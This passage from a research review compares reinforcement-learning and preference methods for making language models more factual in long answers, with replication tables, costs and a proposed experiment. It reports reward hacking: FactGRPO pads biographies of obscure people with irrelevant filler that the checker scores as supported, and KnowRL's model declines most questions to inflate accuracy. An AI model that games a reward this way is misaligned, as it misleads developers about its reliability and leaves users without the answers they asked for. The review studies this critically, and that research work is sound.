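| Continuous VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with the quality judge made long responses less accurate, as can happen when human raters favour fluent detail. The binary reward reduced errors most and hardly affected quality. To measure the accuracy of long responses, Chen and colleagues split them into claims and checked each with another company's model. This procedure differed from the one used in training, which makes the result more convincing than if they had used the same checker for both.

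*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the checker to label a model's reasoning instead of scoring its answers. VeriScore checks each step of the reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps, and the model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer. In a second stage, smaller models learn from a larger model trained the same way. The prompts were 8,000 questions from Reddit.

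The first stage raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8% across five test sets, while recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's combined score rose from 61.5 to 71.8.

The same paper re-ran both rewards as baselines and got much weaker results than their developers had reported. On Qwen3-8B, the combined score barely changed, from 65.6 to 65.2 with the continuous reward and to 65.8 with the binary one. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose to about 68, but precision stayed near 63% and all the gain came from recall. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, and the prompts and scoring also differed. Still, these results hinted at what the independent comparison would find.

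### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues re-ran FLAME, FactAlign and three reinforcement learning methods. They call one of the three, the Meta team's method, FactGRPO. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train models on short questions with known answers. Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method in its original setting.

| Method | Published result | Result of the re-run |
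|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biographies 5.6 points more factual than with standard training, at no cost in helpfulness | 2.6 points more factual, but less helpful |
| FactAlign | 24.8-point gain | 2.7-point gain for the developers' released model, 2.6-point loss when retrained |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on SimpleQA up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7%, but with fewer correct answers |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies up 21.2 points | Up 1.1 points |
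| FAITH | 1.2-point gain without its retrieval stage | 0.3-point gain |

Some of the re-runs were much more limited than the originals. The FactAlign retraining used a smaller model and left out a general data set that the original had mixed in. The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, 11% of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights.

KnowRL's released model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. Its reported accuracy rose because the score excludes questions that the model declines. KnowRL's reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and $-1$ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being correct, its average reward for answering is $3p - 1$, which is better than declining only if $p$ is above two-thirds. With some settings, the model declined nearly every question by the end of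 training.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five training methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the resulting models the same way. The biography columns come from VeriScore. TruthfulQA is a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims | Correct on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
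| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it answers a request for a biography in about three words. The only other significant improvement was on biographies, where FactGRPO raised the combined score, calculated without irrelevant claims, from 0.325 to 0.342. This gain was no longer significant when the researchers changed $K$, the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain.

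The evidence used for checking affected the scores more than the method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points, and FactGRPO went from scoring slightly below the untrained model to scoring significantly above it.

The short training run probably explains only part of FactGRPO's missing gain. The Meta team reported that supervised training alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the re-run, supervised training on the team's released data raised it only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The untrained model started about 9 points higher in the re-run, possibly because the prompts, the length limit or the scoring differed. Such differences may also have made the original gain look larger.

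The comparison covers one small model, with a single training run per method, so it doesn't prove that the published gains were false. But a developer who follows these recipes on a modest budget shouldn't expect to see those gains.

### Filler in long responses

Every method that answers at length produced filler in about two-fifths of its long responses. For biographies, between 178 and 223 of each method's 490 responses contained filler. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims.

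Some of the worst cases were about little-known people. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, FactGRPO responded that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. VeriScore marked nearly every claim as supported, so the response scored 0.93 on the reward's precision term. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. These responses came from a first run without the relevance bonus, but a bonus of 0.1 would have made little difference to scores this high.

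A model trained for longer on this reward could learn to answer the same way about Garrow, admitting in one sentence that it doesn't know who she is and then writing a page on Victorian botany. A developer watching the scores would conclude that the model had become more factual about obscure people.

It is less clear that training caused the filler in this comparison. On biographies, removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by only 4.1, although on general questions FactGRPO's precision fell slightly more. FactGRPO's reward hardly rose during the short run, so the model had little opportunity to learn to exploit it. The Meta team's own results without the relevance bonus are better evidence of reward hacking, because factuality scores rose as the win rate fell.

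The amount of filler is also uncertain. A language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, they judged only 55% of the claims it had removed to be irrelevant.

### Facts, abstention or shorter answers

In online reinforcement learning, the model usually doesn't see the evidence used to check its responses. It learns only which responses scored well. For example, if it never writes that Garrow's moss list came out in 1911, it can't learn the date from the reward. Training can still make the model better at choosing among answers it already gives some of the time, or more cautious about other claims.

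Chen and colleagues separated these effects with PopQA, a set of short questions about subjects of varying popularity. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to decline, training with the binary reward cut its wrong answers from 71% of questions to 27%, while its correct answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. After training, it declined the other 55%. When told to guess, the model got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% after. Training had therefore taught it hardly any new facts but made it much better at withholding wrong answers.

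The binary reward had a similar effect on biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so readers see far fewer errors and lose little correct information.

*Only Say What You Know* directly trains models to leave claims out, since the rewritten answers contain only what was kept from the original ones. Its version of Qwen3-8B wrote answers 63% shorter than before. Mask-DPO also made biographies shorter, but with a greater loss of supported facts. Measured by FActScore, unsupported facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, and supported facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

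The Meta team's result is the main exception, because its model stated 23% more supported claims after training. Training may have drawn out knowledge that the model had but rarely used. Some of the extra claims may be filler, although GPT-4o's slight preference for the responses suggests that most weren't.

For Garrow, caution is probably the best outcome available. A model that gives the four easy facts and declines to give the rest is more useful than one that invents a career for her. But a cautious model can withhold true claims, and it still doesn't provide the biography the user asked for.

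### Did training reach prompts that people couldn't check?

These experiments checked more responses than people could have, but not more prompts. The Meta team, Gu and colleagues, and *Only Say What You Know* each used about 7,000 to 8,000 prompts, far fewer than the 33,000 prompts for which OpenAI's contractors ranked responses for InstructGPT. At $90 per response, it would cost $720,000 to have raters check one response to each of 8,000 prompts.

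Reinforcement learning requires much more checking because the model keeps writing new responses. Chen and colleagues' typical run had 2,000 steps, each with 16 prompts and eight responses per prompt, or 256,000 responses. If each were as long as the Garrow biography, checking them would take raters about 460,000 hours and cost about $23 million, and training would have to pause while they checked each batch. Automated checking made this training possible on prompts for which people could have checked at least one response each.

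The training prompts also don't seem to have been especially obscure. Chen and colleagues discarded any prompt for which a search found fewer than three usable web pages, because sparse evidence makes verdicts unreliable. This filter was sensible, particularly since any claim passed under their reward unless the evidence contradicted it, but it would remove a prompt about Garrow. The Reddit questions are mainly requests for explanations, and the Meta team selected prompts for being realistic and factual, not for being rare.

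The tests include some little-known subjects. Training with the binary reward cut Qwen3-8B's share of wrong claims from 47.6% to 29.2% on real-world names from WildHallucinations, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The share fell from 76.2% to 45.8% on biographies of people from all five of Min and colleagues' levels of fame. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar subjects to some degree. But these figures are averages, and a model could achieve them by improving on the better-known names and saying less about the others.

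If caution learned on familiar subjects transfers well to obscure ones, a developer may not need to check many obscure prompts for training. Someone would still have to check obscure prompts in testing to find out whether the caution transferred.

### Does a wider range of prompts help?

Gu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They varied the number of topics and the number of questions per topic, and used the same checker to label every response. In each row of the table, both models trained on the same number of questions.

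| Questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each | Advantage of more topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% (894 topics) | 69.0% (one question each) | 4.0 points |
| 5,364 | 71.6% (1,788 topics) | 73.0% (two questions each) | 1.5 points |

More topics helped, but the first 894 had already raised the score by 16 points from the untrained model's 49.2%.

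Gu and colleagues also split the training topics into those nearest to the test topics and those furthest away, using the model's own numerical representations to measure distance. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.4% after training on the near topics and 68.9% after training on the far ones. Random splits differed by less than a point. If obscure subjects are far from well-known ones by this measure, training on well-known subjects would help less with obscure ones. They didn't test this, because they varied the number and closeness of topics but not how well known the topics were. They also scored these comparisons only with the checker that had labelled the training data.

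An experiment on coverage would have to vary obscurity while keeping label quality the same. Otherwise, adding obscure prompts would also add worse labels, and the two effects could cancel out. A developer could train three copies of one model with DPO, using the same number of prompts and claims for each:

1. The first copy trains on well-known subjects only.
2. The second trains on an even mix of well-known and obscure subjects.
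3. The third trains on the same mix as the second, but with the automated checker's own labels.

For the first two copies, specialists with enough time would label every claim. The developer would then flip some labels at random to match the checker's error rates on well-known subjects. The rate of accepting false claims and the rate of rejecting true ones would each need to match, because the two kinds of error train different habits into a model. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of range, and comparing the second and third would show the harm from the checker's extra mistakes on obscure subjects.

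The test should use obscure subjects that none of the copies trained on, and the judges should not know which copy wrote each response. They would count true claims, false claims, refusals and filler separately. A separate set of short questions, on which the copies have to guess if unsure, would show whether they had learned facts or only caution. Since the differences may be only a few points, each copy would need several training runs.

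With 1,000 prompts per copy and two responses to each, the labels would cost about $720,000 at the earlier rates, and three-quarters of that would go to the obscure half of the mix. A cheaper first attempt could use questions with numerical answers in a database, such as the river lengths that Braslavski and colleagues took from Wikidata. Labels would then cost almost nothing for both the least-known and best-known rivers, but the developer would have to check a sample from each group because the database contains errors.
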